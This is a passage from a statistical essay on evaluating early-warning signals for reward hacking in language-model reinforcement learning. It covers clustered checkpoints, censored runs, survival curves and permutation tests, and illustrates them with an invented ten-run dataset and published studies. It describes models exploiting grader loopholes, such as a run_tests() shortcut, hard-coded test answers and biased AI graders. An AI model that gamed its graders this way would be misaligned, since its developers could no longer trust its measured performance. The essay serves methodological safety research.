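The two hundred checkpoints probably come from at least two runs, because a single run with an onset near step 164 could not supply that many before onset, even if the team saved one at every step. Checkpoints from the same run share a seed and a training history, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations. If one run happens to have a strong precursor and early hacking, all of its checkpoints will tend to support the same conclusion.

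Treating such measurements as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with ten measurements on each of two rats, drawn from a population whose true mean is 50. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval for the mean of 32.9 to 40.2, and a p-value of 0.0000003 for the test that the mean is 50. Averaging each rat's measurements first, for a sample size of two, gives an interval of −46 to 119 and a p-value of 0.29. With more measurements of these two rats, we would know their averages more precisely but learn almost nothing more about other rats.

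The mistake can produce many false discoveries. In Lazic's example, two groups have ten observations each, with a modest correlation of 0.30 within groups. The false positive rate would then be 37% instead of the intended 5%. In the one journal issue Lazic examined, 12% of papers made the mistake, and another 36% gave too little information to rule it out.

Sikkel, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, give a formula for how much clustered data are worth:

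effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of measurements, *m* is the number from each run, and *r* is the within-run correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. The correlation is 0 if two measurements from one run are no more alike than two from different runs, and 1 if all measurements from a run are identical. The quantity in parentheses is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering reduces the effective sample size.

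Suppose the 200 checkpoints came from five runs, with 40 from each and a within-run correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5, or 20.5, so the checkpoints carry about as much information as 10 independent observations. At a correlation of 0.9, that number falls to between five and six. With only two runs of 100 checkpoints each and a correlation of 0.5, it is about four.

Saving more checkpoints hardly helps. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of runs divided by *r*, which is 10 for five runs with a correlation of 0.5. Even a thousand checkpoints from each of the five runs would be equivalent to only about 10 independent observations, while adding five more runs would double that number.

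The formula is only a rough guide for training data because it assumes that any two checkpoints in a run are equally correlated, whereas neighboring checkpoints usually resemble each other more than distant ones. Beigi and colleagues' forecasts also reuse readings, since the hack rate at step 120 can be the outcome for a checkpoint at step 100 and a predictor for step 140. An effective sample of 10 applies to averages over checkpoints, but an estimate of how often the alarm precedes onset rests on at most five observations, one per run.

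Correcting for clustering can change a conclusion even when the correlation within clusters is modest. In Sikkel and colleagues' measurements of calcium in rat heart cells, the correlation between cells from the same animal ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. For the measure with the lowest correlation, the correction raised the p-value for a difference between healthy and failing hearts from 0.018 to 0.109.

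Runs that start from copies of the same checkpoint are also related. Beigi and colleagues copied their model at step 180 and trained three of the copies, leaving a different loophole open in each. The part of the precursor specific to each loophole rose 12, 15 and 17 steps before the matching hacks. Because the copies share their first 180 steps and had already learned to hack, these results are good evidence that this model adapts consistently, but they provide little information about first onsets under other seeds.

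Lazic's remedies include calculating a single summary for each subject and analyzing only the summaries. A table with one lead time per training run does this. Teams can also keep the individual checkpoints and fit a statistical model that includes the differences between runs, but they have to estimate those differences from the few runs available. Repeated measurements can still make each run's number more precise. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran some of their hacking detectors several times on the same run and averaged the predicted onsets into one estimate.

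### A perfect score from two or three models

EleutherAI's study has the same problem in a different form, because its repeated units are types of exploit instead of checkpoints. The researchers wanted to know whether early signs could predict which exploits a model would eventually learn. They trained GPT-OSS-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, on coding problems whose graders had deliberate flaws. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the model learned by imitating examples of exploits. They then tested it on types of exploit not in those examples.

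To estimate the rates of exploits that were still rare, the researchers trained a copy of the model to write exploits directly, without reasoning. When they let this copy reason again, its reasoning often led toward an exploit. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model, let it continue, and checked how often it produced an exploit.

This makes exploits far more common than they naturally are, so the method gives each one a smaller weight. The weight is the probability that the original model would write the opening by itself, divided by the probability that the copy would. If an opening is a thousand times less likely to come from the original model than from the copy, an exploit that follows it counts as one thousandth of an exploit. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

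The early estimates of exploit rates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. The researchers found that most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, and they had not designed their openings to imitate that reasoning. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their values. The researchers fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict whether the model would exploit each type more than 10% of the time before training ended.

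The slopes had an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Among the 16 predictions, each of the 6 positives had a steeper slope than all 10 negatives. Openings written by another language model had an AUC of only 0.52 at the same point.

If the 16 predictions were independent and the slopes had no predictive value, a perfect ranking would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. But the predictions came from only two or three fine-tuned models. The write-up mentions one control model in one place and two in another, and 16 predictions would fit eight exploit types in each of two models. All six positives came from the model trained on exploits, and most of the negatives came from models trained on other data.

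A signal could therefore score well just by being higher for the model that had trained on exploits. A meaningless signal would be highest for that model half the time with two models and a third of the time with three. If two models each supplied eight predictions with a within-model correlation of 0.5, the design effect would make the 16 predictions equivalent to between three and four independent observations. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to about two.

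The comparison within the exploit-trained model is more informative. Two of its eight exploit types stayed below the 10% threshold, and both had lower slopes than the six that crossed it. If the types were independent, a random ranking would put those two last with probability 1 in 28. This is some evidence that the method can distinguish exploits within one model, but it comes from one training run and two negative cases.

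EleutherAI raises most of these objections itself. It warns that the task was probably too easy, that two negatives from the exploit-trained model are too few for a confident conclusion, and that the training and test exploits were similar in style and format. It chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no others. It used supervised fine-tuning to run more experiments and get more predictable learning curves, but developers need warnings about runs that are hard to predict. It proposes testing on reinforcement learning runs in which the same training data produces both hacking and honest outcomes.

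## Runs that never hack and the spread of onset times

Two of the ten invented runs reached step 400 without hacking. These runs are censored, but going that long without hacking is still evidence about the recipe. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes the same situation in cancer research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends.

### Three ways to mishandle a clean run

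The simplest mistake is to drop the clean runs. The eight known onsets have a mean of 191 steps, which makes hacking seem to start earlier than it does, because the dropped runs went longest without hacking. This can even make a safer recipe look worse. Suppose a better grader also kept the three slowest runs clean, with onsets at 210, 240 and 320. The mean of the five remaining onsets would be 152 steps, so hacking would seem to start 39 steps sooner.

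A team may instead keep the clean runs but report that 20% of runs never hack, when the data show only that 20% had not hacked by step 400. If training had ended at step 300, run 8 would also have counted as never hacking, although it began hacking at step 320.

A run may also show no hacking because the model has learned very little. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested a method meant to prevent reward hacking and found no hacking under one version of it, but the runs were at least 300 times shorter than those in the original study. According to the paper, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

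The remaining mistake is to record a clean run's last training step as its onset, as Deng and colleagues do when they evaluate their predictions. In the invented set, both clean runs would get an onset of 400, and the mean would rise to 233. That mean depends on when the team stopped training. If both runs stayed clean until step 800, the mean would be 313 under the same recipe.

The figure of 233 does have a correct interpretation. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define the restricted mean as the average time to the event when every time is capped at a chosen limit:

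restricted mean = average of min(onset, 400)

So 233 is the average number of steps that a run stays clean within the first 400. This average is valid for comparing recipes if the limit is the same for all of them, but it does not estimate the mean onset. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* points out that estimating the full mean without extrapolating requires a study long enough for the share without the event to fall to zero.

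The median is easier to estimate. The two clean runs would be the slowest of the ten whether they hacked at step 401 or step 8,000, so the median is the same either way. This holds as long as fewer than half of the runs are censored. A team can often estimate lower percentiles, such as the step by which the first fifth of runs hack, even if most runs never hack.

### Building a Kaplan–Meier curve

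A *Kaplan–Meier curve* estimates the share of runs still clean at each step, using every run for as long as the team observed it. The share starts at 1 and changes only when a run begins to hack:

new share = old share × (1 − onsets at this step ÷ runs still clean just before it)

| Onset step | Clean runs just before | Multiply by | Share still clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
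| 140 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 170 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 180 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| 210 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.4 |
| 240 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| 320 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.2 |

The curve then stays at 0.2 until step 400, where the data end. The median is the first step at which no more than half of the runs are clean, which is step 180. The curve is flat at exactly one half from step 180 to step 210, and another common rule takes the midpoint of that stretch, 195. The statistics program R follows this second rule, according to R Documentation's *quantile.survfit*. A difference of 15 steps is large compared with a mean lead time of 39, so a paper should state its rule. Dropping the clean runs would give a median of 175.

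The restricted mean is the area under the curve up to step 400. Multiplying the width of each flat stretch by its height and adding the results gives 120 × 1 + 20 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.2, or 233 steps.

With the better grader from the earlier example, five of the ten runs would stay clean and the curve would stop falling at one half. The first rule would still give 180, but the midpoint would be unknown because the flat stretch would have no observed end. If a sixth run also stayed clean, neither rule would give a median.

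In this example, we could get the same shares by counting the clean runs and dividing by ten. The method becomes useful when runs end at different times. Suppose a server failure had ended run 6 at step 160, before its onset at 210. Six clean runs would then remain at step 170 instead of seven, and the onset of hacking in one of them would lower the share from 0.7 to 0.7 × 5/6, or 0.58. The share would reach 0.47 at step 180 and end at 0.23. Dropping run 6 entirely would give a final share of 0.22, and counting it as clean to the end would give 0.30.

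The calculation assumes that run 6 would have continued like the other runs that were still clean at step 160. That is reasonable if a server failure ended the run, but wrong if someone stopped it because its outputs were starting to look suspicious, since it was then probably closer to hacking than the others. Clark and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, in which patients leave a trial because their condition is getting worse, and warn that standard methods are not valid in such cases.

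A study of a precursor can easily cause this censoring itself if a script halts training whenever the alarm goes off. The team then cannot observe any onset that would have followed the alarm, so it has no positive lead times and cannot tell which alarms were right. Runs used to test a precursor therefore have to continue past the alarm.

### How well five runs predict five more

Deng and colleagues' October 2026 study provides unusually good data on how much onset varies between seeds. Its 325 runs covered 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In 305 of the runs, the model could exploit the run_tests() loophole. In the other 20, it could see a few example tests and earn the full reward by hard-coding their answers.

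Their main test used eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, with ten seeds each. The recipes differed in the order of the puzzles, the number of answers per puzzle and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The researchers randomly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the errors. They also tested SimHack, a simulator that predicts a recipe's onset without any runs of that recipe.

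| Recipe | Error of five real runs | Error of SimHack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Easiest puzzles first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Random order, first version | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| 64 answers per puzzle | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Most hack-prone puzzles first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Random order, second version | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| 32 answers per puzzle | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| Most hack-prone puzzles last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
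| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The average error of 23.5% measures the distance between two noisy medians, each from a small group of runs. If the two medians vary independently and follow a bell curve, that distance is on average √2 times as large as the distance from either one to the recipe's true median. A single five-run median would then be off by about 17% on average, and by about 31% for the worst recipe.

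We can also work backward to estimate the spread of single runs. If onsets follow a bell curve, two five-run medians differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. For every recipe except the one with zero error, this puts the standard deviation of onset between about 15% and 74% of the median, with an average near 45%. These figures are rough because real onsets are probably skewed. In the invented set, the eight known onsets have a standard deviation of 65 steps, or 36% of the median, which is fairly typical.

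Clean runs may have inflated some of these errors. If four of a recipe's ten runs never reached onset and were assigned the last training step, then in about half of all random splits one group would contain at least three of them, and its median would be the last step. Late onsets and clean runs are plausible for the recipe with the largest error, because it puts the most hack-prone puzzles last. But the published errors don't include a count of clean runs for each recipe.

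The recipe with zero error appears to have had no runs that reached onset. Real onsets vary, so two groups of five would almost never have the same median in all 100 splits. But if no run had hacked, every onset would have been set to the last step and every group would have matched. The errors for the 20th percentile of onset were also zero, and with the usual way of calculating percentiles, even one hacking run out of ten would have made the two groups differ. Readers could check this inference once Deng and colleagues release their data.

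If the inference is right, that recipe tests only whether a method can predict that hacking will not happen in time. Excluding that recipe would raise the average error from 23.5% to 26.9% for five real runs and from 11.3% to 12.9% for the simulator.

### What SimHack does

SimHack simulates reinforcement learning without training a language model. For each puzzle, it stores the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else, starting from values measured on the model before any reinforcement learning. At each simulated step, it draws random answers from these probabilities, scores each against the other answers to the same puzzle, and shifts the probabilities toward the types of answer that scored well. Success on one puzzle also changes the probabilities for others, by amounts learned from real runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onset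 times.

For the main test, it learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random puzzle order. Those ten runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49. At that rate, five real runs for each of the eight recipes would take nearly 2,000 GPU-hours.

The simulator's 11.3% error is surprisingly low, since by the reasoning above even a perfect prediction of the true median would miss a five-run median by about 17% on average. The low error may be due to chance with these recipes, or 17% may be too high because the onset times are far from a bell curve. Either way, much of the measured error probably comes from noise in the real runs, so the simulator may be more accurate than 11.3% suggests.

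The simulator had almost no advantage over five real runs in predicting early onsets, which matter most to a developer deciding how long to train. For the 20th percentile of onset times, Deng and colleagues used a loss that penalizes late predictions four times as heavily as early ones. The average loss was 7.9% for the simulator and 8.3% for the five real runs, and the simulator did worse on three of the eight recipes.

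The simulator ranked the recipes by median onset more accurately than five real runs per recipe did. Its rank correlation with the real order was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.67 for the five runs. The recipe with zero error raised both correlations. If it always ranked as the slowest to hack, leaving it out would lower them to about 0.78 and 0.50. A team that ranks recipes by training each one five times could therefore easily get the order wrong.

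Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new puzzle orders that should delay hacking. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. If any of the new orders had its median set to the last step because most of its runs never hacked, the true delay is longer.

### Ten runs out of ten against six out of ten

When some runs stay clean, a team may want to compare how often two recipes hack instead of how soon. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a later paper from the team that made the December 2025 benchmark of defenses, does this with ten seeds per setting. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of 992 coding puzzles with the run_tests() loophole. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy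 set. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easy set.

Four of the 20 runs never hacked, and all four were from the easy set. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split this uneven if difficulty had no effect. The four runs would then be a random choice from the 20, and all of them would come from the easy set with probability 210/4,845, or 4.3%. It is equally likely that all four would come from the hard set, so the two-sided p-value is 0.087.

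This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, even though a gap of 40 percentage points sounds large. If one more of the runs on the easy set had stayed clean, p would have been 0.033. The one-sided value of 0.043 would be right only if the researchers had decided beforehand to test for less hacking on easier puzzles and to ignore the opposite result. Studies with three seeds per recipe can't get below 0.05 on a two-sided test, because even three hacking runs against none gives a p of 0.10.

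Fisher's test doesn't take into account when each run began to hack. The *logrank test*, which Clark and colleagues describe as the most widely used way to compare survival curves, includes the timing and can handle censored runs. At each onset, it divides one expected onset between the groups in proportion to their clean runs. If eight easy runs and four hard runs are still clean when the next run starts hacking, the easy group is expected to have two thirds of an onset and the hard group one third. The test then compares each group's total expected onsets with its actual number. With only ten runs per group, calculating the p-value by shuffling the runs between the groups is safer than using the standard approximation.

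Wong and colleagues report that hacking began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set (p < 0.001). If that average leaves out the runs that never hacked, it understates the delay, because it omits the easy-set runs that went longest without hacking.

Their definition of hacking may have the opposite effect, because they count a run as hacking once its hacks outnumber its correct answers. A hack rate of 30% could therefore count as hacking on the hard set, where few answers are correct, but not on the easy set. This higher threshold could cause some of the delay, although it matters less for runs that end up hacking on most of their answers.

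The researchers also checked whether the clean runs were merely slow to start hacking. They extended all ten easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, and the hack rates hardly changed. If each clean run had still had the earlier 60% chance of starting to hack within 400 steps, all four would have stayed clean only about 3% of the time. This is good evidence that the risk had fallen, but it does not show that the risk was gone, because four runs with a 20% chance each would all stay clean about 41% of the time.

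### Alarms in runs that stay clean

Clean runs have no lead time, so a table of lead times covers only a selected sample of runs, which tends to make the average lead too short. An alarm at step 260 in a 400-step run can have a recorded lead of at most 140 steps, because any later onset would fall after the end of training. If the invented runs had stopped at step 300, run 8 would have counted as clean, and its 120-step lead, the longest in the set, would be missing from the table.

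The same selection can make a precursor look more trustworthy than it is, because the table leaves out false alarms. Ecologists face this problem when they look for signs that a population is about to collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated 1,000 populations in an unchanging environment, where there was no gradual decline for a warning signal to detect. Of these, 266 collapsed by chance. Two popular warning signals are rising variance and rising similarity between successive readings. Both measures tended to rise more before these collapses than in identical populations that did not collapse.

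This happened because a population must drift far from its normal size before it collapses, and that drift produces unusual readings that resemble one another. Anyone who studied only the collapsed populations would have concluded that the signals had detected a decline that never took place.

Something similar could happen in training. If a model happens to sample several hacks early, its hack rate and the precursor may both rise briefly. Hacking then takes over in some runs and dies out in others. If researchers look only at the runs that hacked, the precursor will seem to predict hacking, even if it rose just as often in the others. Boettiger and Hastings note that analyzing every replicate avoids this problem in replicated experiments. A team that trains ten seeds can do this if it keeps the runs that never hacked.

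It is a mistake to confuse the fraction of hacking runs in which the alarm went off beforehand with the fraction of alarms that are followed by hacking. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial markets, found rising variability before every known crash it examined, but also seven strong rises with no crash afterward.

How often hacking follows an alarm also depends on how common hacking is. In the invented set, the alarm went off before onset in seven of the eight hacking runs and also went off in one of the two clean runs. Suppose another recipe had the same alarm rates but only 10% of its runs hacked. In 100 runs, the alarm would go off before onset in about 9 of the 10 hacking runs and would also go off in 45 of the 90 clean runs, so hacking would follow only about 16% of these alarms. The 50% false-alarm rate is little more than a guess, because it comes from only two clean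 runs.

A complete table therefore has a row for every run and distinguishes four outcomes in the invented set:

| Outcome | Runs | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm before onset | 1 to 6, and 8 | Positive lead time |
| Alarm after onset | 7 | Negative lead time |
| Alarm but no onset | 9 | Alarm at 260, still clean at 400 |
| No alarm and no onset | 10 | No alarm, still clean at 400 |

A fifth possibility is that a run hacks without any alarm. Such a run also has no lead time, but it counts as a failure when the team estimates how reliably the precursor gives warning.

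The alarm in run 9 should not go into the table as a lead of 140 steps, because the lead will be longer if the run ever hacks, and there is no lead to measure if it never does. The alarm is not necessarily wrong, either. Like Beigi and colleagues' precursor after they repaired the tests, it could be a sign that the model is ready to hack even though it is not hacking.

To count false alarms, a team has to decide in advance how long after an alarm to wait for an onset. With a limit of 120 steps, the alarm in run 9 is false, because the run stayed clean for 140 steps afterward. The alarm in run 8 is correct, because hacking began 120 steps later. With a limit of 100 steps, both would be false. An alarm at step 350 with no onset by the end of training at step 400 would be undecided under either limit, because only 50 steps followed it.

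## Testing whether the alarm tracks its own run

Even a complete table can make a worthless alarm look perfect. An alarm set to ring at step 1 of every run contains no information about any run, yet in the second invented set it comes before onset in all eight hacking runs, with a mean lead of 190 steps. The precursor leads in only seven of the eight, by 39 steps on average.

Earthquake prediction has the same problem. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, point out that an alarm covering the whole region for the whole period will catch every earthquake without indicating when or where one will happen. They would compare any prediction method with a simple automatic rule. For reward hacking, the simplest such rule is a *fixed-step alarm*, which rings at the same step in every run.

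The usual test for a count such as seven out of eight is the *sign test*. Its null hypothesis is that each alarm is equally likely to come before or after onset. Under that hypothesis, the probability of seven or more early alarms in eight runs is 9/256, so the precursor gets a one-sided p of 0.035. The step-1 alarm, which leads in all eight runs, gets 1/256, or 0.004. Both p-values are valid for testing whether the alarm usually comes before onset, but they don't measure whether it responds to the run. An alarm unrelated to hacking need not lead half the time, because it will lead in nearly every run if it tends to fire early in training and in hardly any if it tends to fire late.

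Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues (2023) raise a similar concern about epilepsy in *Seizure forecasting*. If a device issues warnings at random but always waits a while between them, a test against completely random warnings will eventually reject that null hypothesis because of the waiting time, even though the device cannot predict seizures. They conclude that there is no single chance level and recommend estimating chance by shuffling the real data, even when theory gives a value such as 0.5.

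### Why rising curves correlate

Within a single run, a correlation between the precursor and the hack rate is no better as evidence. If one signal rises linearly with the step number and another rises with its square, their correlation is 0.97, whatever they measure. The step number itself would correlate strongly with most hack rates.

Slow drift, even without steady growth, is enough to make unrelated time series correlate. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Cycles can also produce such correlations. According to *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independent simulations of the same predator and prey populations often correlate over time.

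Pseudoreplication makes the p-values wrong. Harris (2020) explains in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* that standard correlation tests assume all samples are independent. For two simulated neurons in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, the true 5% limits for a t-value were well beyond the usual cutoff of about 2.

*Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* likens analyzing a single pair of series to examining one patient to find out whether diabetes and vision loss are related. With many independent trials, researchers can check whether two series from the same trial match better than two from different trials. Neuroscientists do this by swapping whole recordings between sessions. For example, *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* tests whether brain activity predicts behavior in its own session better than in other sessions.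 The method allows any amount of drift within a session but requires all sessions to have the same length. Training runs with different seeds can take the place of sessions.

One of Beigi and colleagues' results needs such a test. Across checkpoints, their precursor score explained 77% of the variance in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. They acknowledge that a shared trend over training could produce this fit, but argue that timing rules it out, because the precursor rose about 45 steps before the misalignment did. But an alarm that always fires at step 1 would also come before the misalignment. It would be better evidence if, across seeds, the runs where the precursor rose earlier were also the runs where misalignment rose earlier.

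### Re-pairing alarms and onsets

For alarms and onsets, the test works as follows.

1. Choose a statistic, such as the number of runs in which the alarm leads, and calculate it for the real pairs.
2. Keep the alarms in place and shuffle the onsets among the runs.
3. Recalculate the statistic for every possible shuffle, or for several thousand random ones if there are too many.
4. The p-value is the share of pairings, including the real one, that do at least as well as the real one.

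This is a *permutation test* of the null hypothesis that a run's alarm carries no information about that run's onset. In the invented set, we can find the chance level by counting how many of the eight onsets come after each alarm.

| Alarm step | Onsets after it |
|---|---|
| 80 | 8 |
| 110 | 8 |
| 120 | 7 |
| 140 | 6 |
| 150 | 5 |
| 170 | 4 |
| 200 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 |

The alarm leads in 42 of the 64 possible combinations, so an alarm with the same timing but no connection to its run would lead 66% of the time. Eight runs have 40,320 possible pairings. In 2,340 of these, the alarm leads in exactly seven runs, and in another 64 it leads in all eight. The p-value is therefore 2,404/40,320, or 0.060, compared with 0.035 from the sign test.

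Rerunning the sign test with 66% in place of 50% gives a p of 0.18, but this wrongly treats the eight results as independent. A re-pairing assigns each onset to only one run. The alarm at step 250 leads only if it is paired with the latest onset, which can't happen if that onset has gone to a run with an early alarm. The number of leads therefore varies less than it would in eight independent tosses, so the chance of seven or more leads out of eight is below 0.18.

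The step-1 alarm gets the result it deserves. It leads in all eight runs under every pairing, so its p-value is 1.

### The mean lead cannot show tracking

The mean lead is the mean onset minus the mean alarm, which is 191.25 − 152.5 = 38.75 steps here. Shuffling the onsets among the runs changes neither mean, so the mean lead is the same under all 40,320 pairings. A long mean lead therefore cannot show that a signal is specific to its run, however many seeds a team trains. Beigi and colleagues' 40-step lead has the same limitation because it was read from averaged curves.

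A rank correlation does depend on the pairing. We rank the alarms from earliest to latest, do the same for the onsets, and compare the two ranks of each run:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

In the invented set, the ranks match in runs 1 and 2 and differ by one in the other six runs. The squared differences sum to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/504, or 0.93. Of the 40,320 possible pairings, 45 give a correlation at least this high, so p is 0.001.

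The ranks give much stronger evidence than the count did from the same eight runs, because they show that late alarms went with late onsets. The count shows only whether each alarm was early, and most of these alarms would have been early for most onsets. A team should choose its statistic before seeing the data, since trying several and reporting the best would make the p-value too small.

We can include the two clean runs by ranking a missing alarm or onset as later than all the observed ones. Run 9 had a very late alarm and run 10 had none, which fits the pattern, and the correlation rises to 0.96. This ranking works because both runs lasted the full 400 steps. A run that ended at step 160 would have no clear rank.

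An alarm can have a high rank correlation with onset and still come too late. If it rang exactly 20 steps after every onset, the correlation would be 1. A claim of early warning therefore needs the lead times as well as the correlation.

A small p-value also doesn't show that the precursor adds anything to simpler measurements. Luen and Stark demonstrated this with a deliberately naive rule, which predicted after each earthquake that another at least as large would follow nearby within 21 days. For 2000 to 2004, the rule predicted only 85 of 2,013 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more. But it never predicted more than 48 in 1,000 random shuffles of the earthquake times, so p was below 0.001. The rule passed because earthquakes cluster, which was already well known.

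The equivalent in training would be an alarm that rings when the hack rate first reaches 2%. It would probably track onset well, because a run in which hacking starts to spread early will usually reach 50% early too. Some seeds may also learn faster, so everything from reward to answer length changes sooner. A team can run the same test on simple alarms like these. If the training reward tracks onset as closely as an elaborate precursor does, the team has not shown that the precursor is worth the extra work.

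### The smallest p-value that a few runs allow

With *n* runs there are *n*! pairings (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). The real pairing always counts toward the p-value, which therefore cannot be smaller than 1/*n*!.

| Runs with an alarm and an onset | Pairings | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |

With a one-sided test, a study with three hacking runs cannot get a p-value below 0.05 this way, even if its precursor is perfect. With four runs, it can do so only if the alarms and onsets are in exactly the same order.

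The number of leads reaches the minimum p even less often. It does so only if the real pairing is the only one in which every alarm leads, which requires each alarm to come after the onsets of all the faster runs. When lead times are long compared with the gaps between onsets, every alarm will lead in many of the pairings. In the invented set, even eight leads out of eight would have given a p of 0.0016, above the minimum of 1/40,320.

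Three runs can provide slightly more evidence if the team compares whole curves, matching each precursor curve to the hack-rate curve it most resembles by a similarity measure fixed in advance. If the precursor curves are independent draws from one recipe and unrelated to the hack rates, all three have the same probability of matching the first hack-rate curve, and likewise for the second and third. The chance that all three match the hack-rate curve from their own run is the product of those three probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, their product cannot exceed (1/3)³, or 0.037. For *n* runs, the limit is 1/*nⁿ*. But with three runs, only three correct matches would count as evidence, and one noisy curve could prevent that.

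### When the runs are not interchangeable

The permutation test assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every pairing of alarms with onsets is equally likely if the alarm has no connection to its run's onset. Runs that differ only in their seed satisfy this assumption, but runs from different recipes may not. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) points out that shuffling trials tests both that the signals are independent and that the trials all come from the same distribution. A small p-value could mean that either is false.

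Suppose a team pools four runs of a fast recipe with four of a slow one. The fast runs have alarms near step 50 and onsets near step 100, and the slow runs have alarms near step 250 and onsets near step 300. Within each recipe, alarm timing is unrelated to onset timing. All eight alarms come before their onsets, and re-pairing alarms with onsets preserves this only if every slow-run alarm gets a slow-run onset. That happens in 4! × 4!, or 576, of the 40,320 pairings, so p is 0.014. This low p-value comes only from the difference between recipes, even though it makes the alarm appear to track its own run. A lower learning rate could create such a difference by delaying both alarms and onsets.

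The remedy is to shuffle onsets only among runs of the same recipe. In this example, all 576 of the resulting pairings have a perfect score, so p becomes 1.

Wang and colleagues' study includes a real example of this comparison. They trained a model against AI graders with a planted bias, such as a preference for certain words or for answers that praise themselves. In the first 60 steps of each run, they measured how strongly use of the biased feature was associated with success at the real task. Hacking tended to begin sooner when the association was stronger. Across the six runs that hacked, the rank correlation between the strength of the association and the onset of hacking works out to −0.83. Of the 720 possible pairings, 21 give a correlation at least as negative, so the one-sided p is 0.029.

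But each of the six runs had a different combination of bias and dataset, so the result is evidence that the early association helps predict which kinds of bias a model will exploit first. Testing whether it can also distinguish a fast seed from a slow one under the same bias would require several seeds for each combination.

Exchangeability can also fail within one recipe, for example if a software update halfway through the study changes both the precursor and the speed of training, or if some runs branch from a shared checkpoint.

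### When a fixed-step alarm is good enough

A developer might reply that a warning doesn't have to track the run to be useful. If a recipe never starts hacking before step 120, a reminder to inspect the outputs at step 110 will always come in time, and it requires no computation. In the invented set, this reminder comes before hacking starts in all eight hacking runs, by 81 steps on average.

This comparison favors the fixed step, because we chose 110 after seeing the onsets. For a fairer test, we set the alarm for each run at the last checkpoint before the earliest onset in the other seven. Run 1 then gets an alarm at step 130, which is 10 steps too late, and the others get one at step 110. The fixed-step alarm now leads onset in seven of the eight runs, as many as the precursor does. In general, if eight runs of a recipe have hacked, the next one to hack has a 1 in 9 chance of starting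 earlier than all of them.

The choice then depends on how much inspection each warning requires and how bad it is to miss an onset. *Earthquake Prediction* (2008) adds the cost of each missed event to the cost of keeping an alarm on. Suppose an alarm means inspecting outputs closely until hacking begins or training ends. In the ten invented runs, the alarm at step 110 would require 1,230 steps of inspection, including 580 in the two clean runs, and would miss no onsets. The precursor would require 460 steps and miss the onset in run 7. The precursor is therefore the better choice unless missing one onset is worse than 770 more steps of inspection.

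A fixed step makes sense when inspection takes little effort, a late warning does a lot of harm, and onsets vary little between seeds. It makes less sense when the alarm halts training, because stopping run 8 at step 110 would lose 210 steps of training before hacking began. A fixed step would also stop every run that was never going to hack.

The fixed step also has to come from runs of the same recipe. Among the six hacking runs in Wang and colleagues' study, onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. An alarm at step 60 would have come before all six, but more than 400 steps early for the run that hacked last. An alarm at step 110, like the one for the invented recipe, would have been late for two runs.

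A developer can use the SimHack simulator to set a fixed step for a recipe that nobody has run yet. Deng and colleagues suggest the 20th percentile of onset as a cautious limit on how long to train. Even if the simulator predicted that percentile exactly, one run in five would start hacking before the limit, and the developer would need a signal from the run itself to know which runs those were.

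## How many seeds a reliability claim needs

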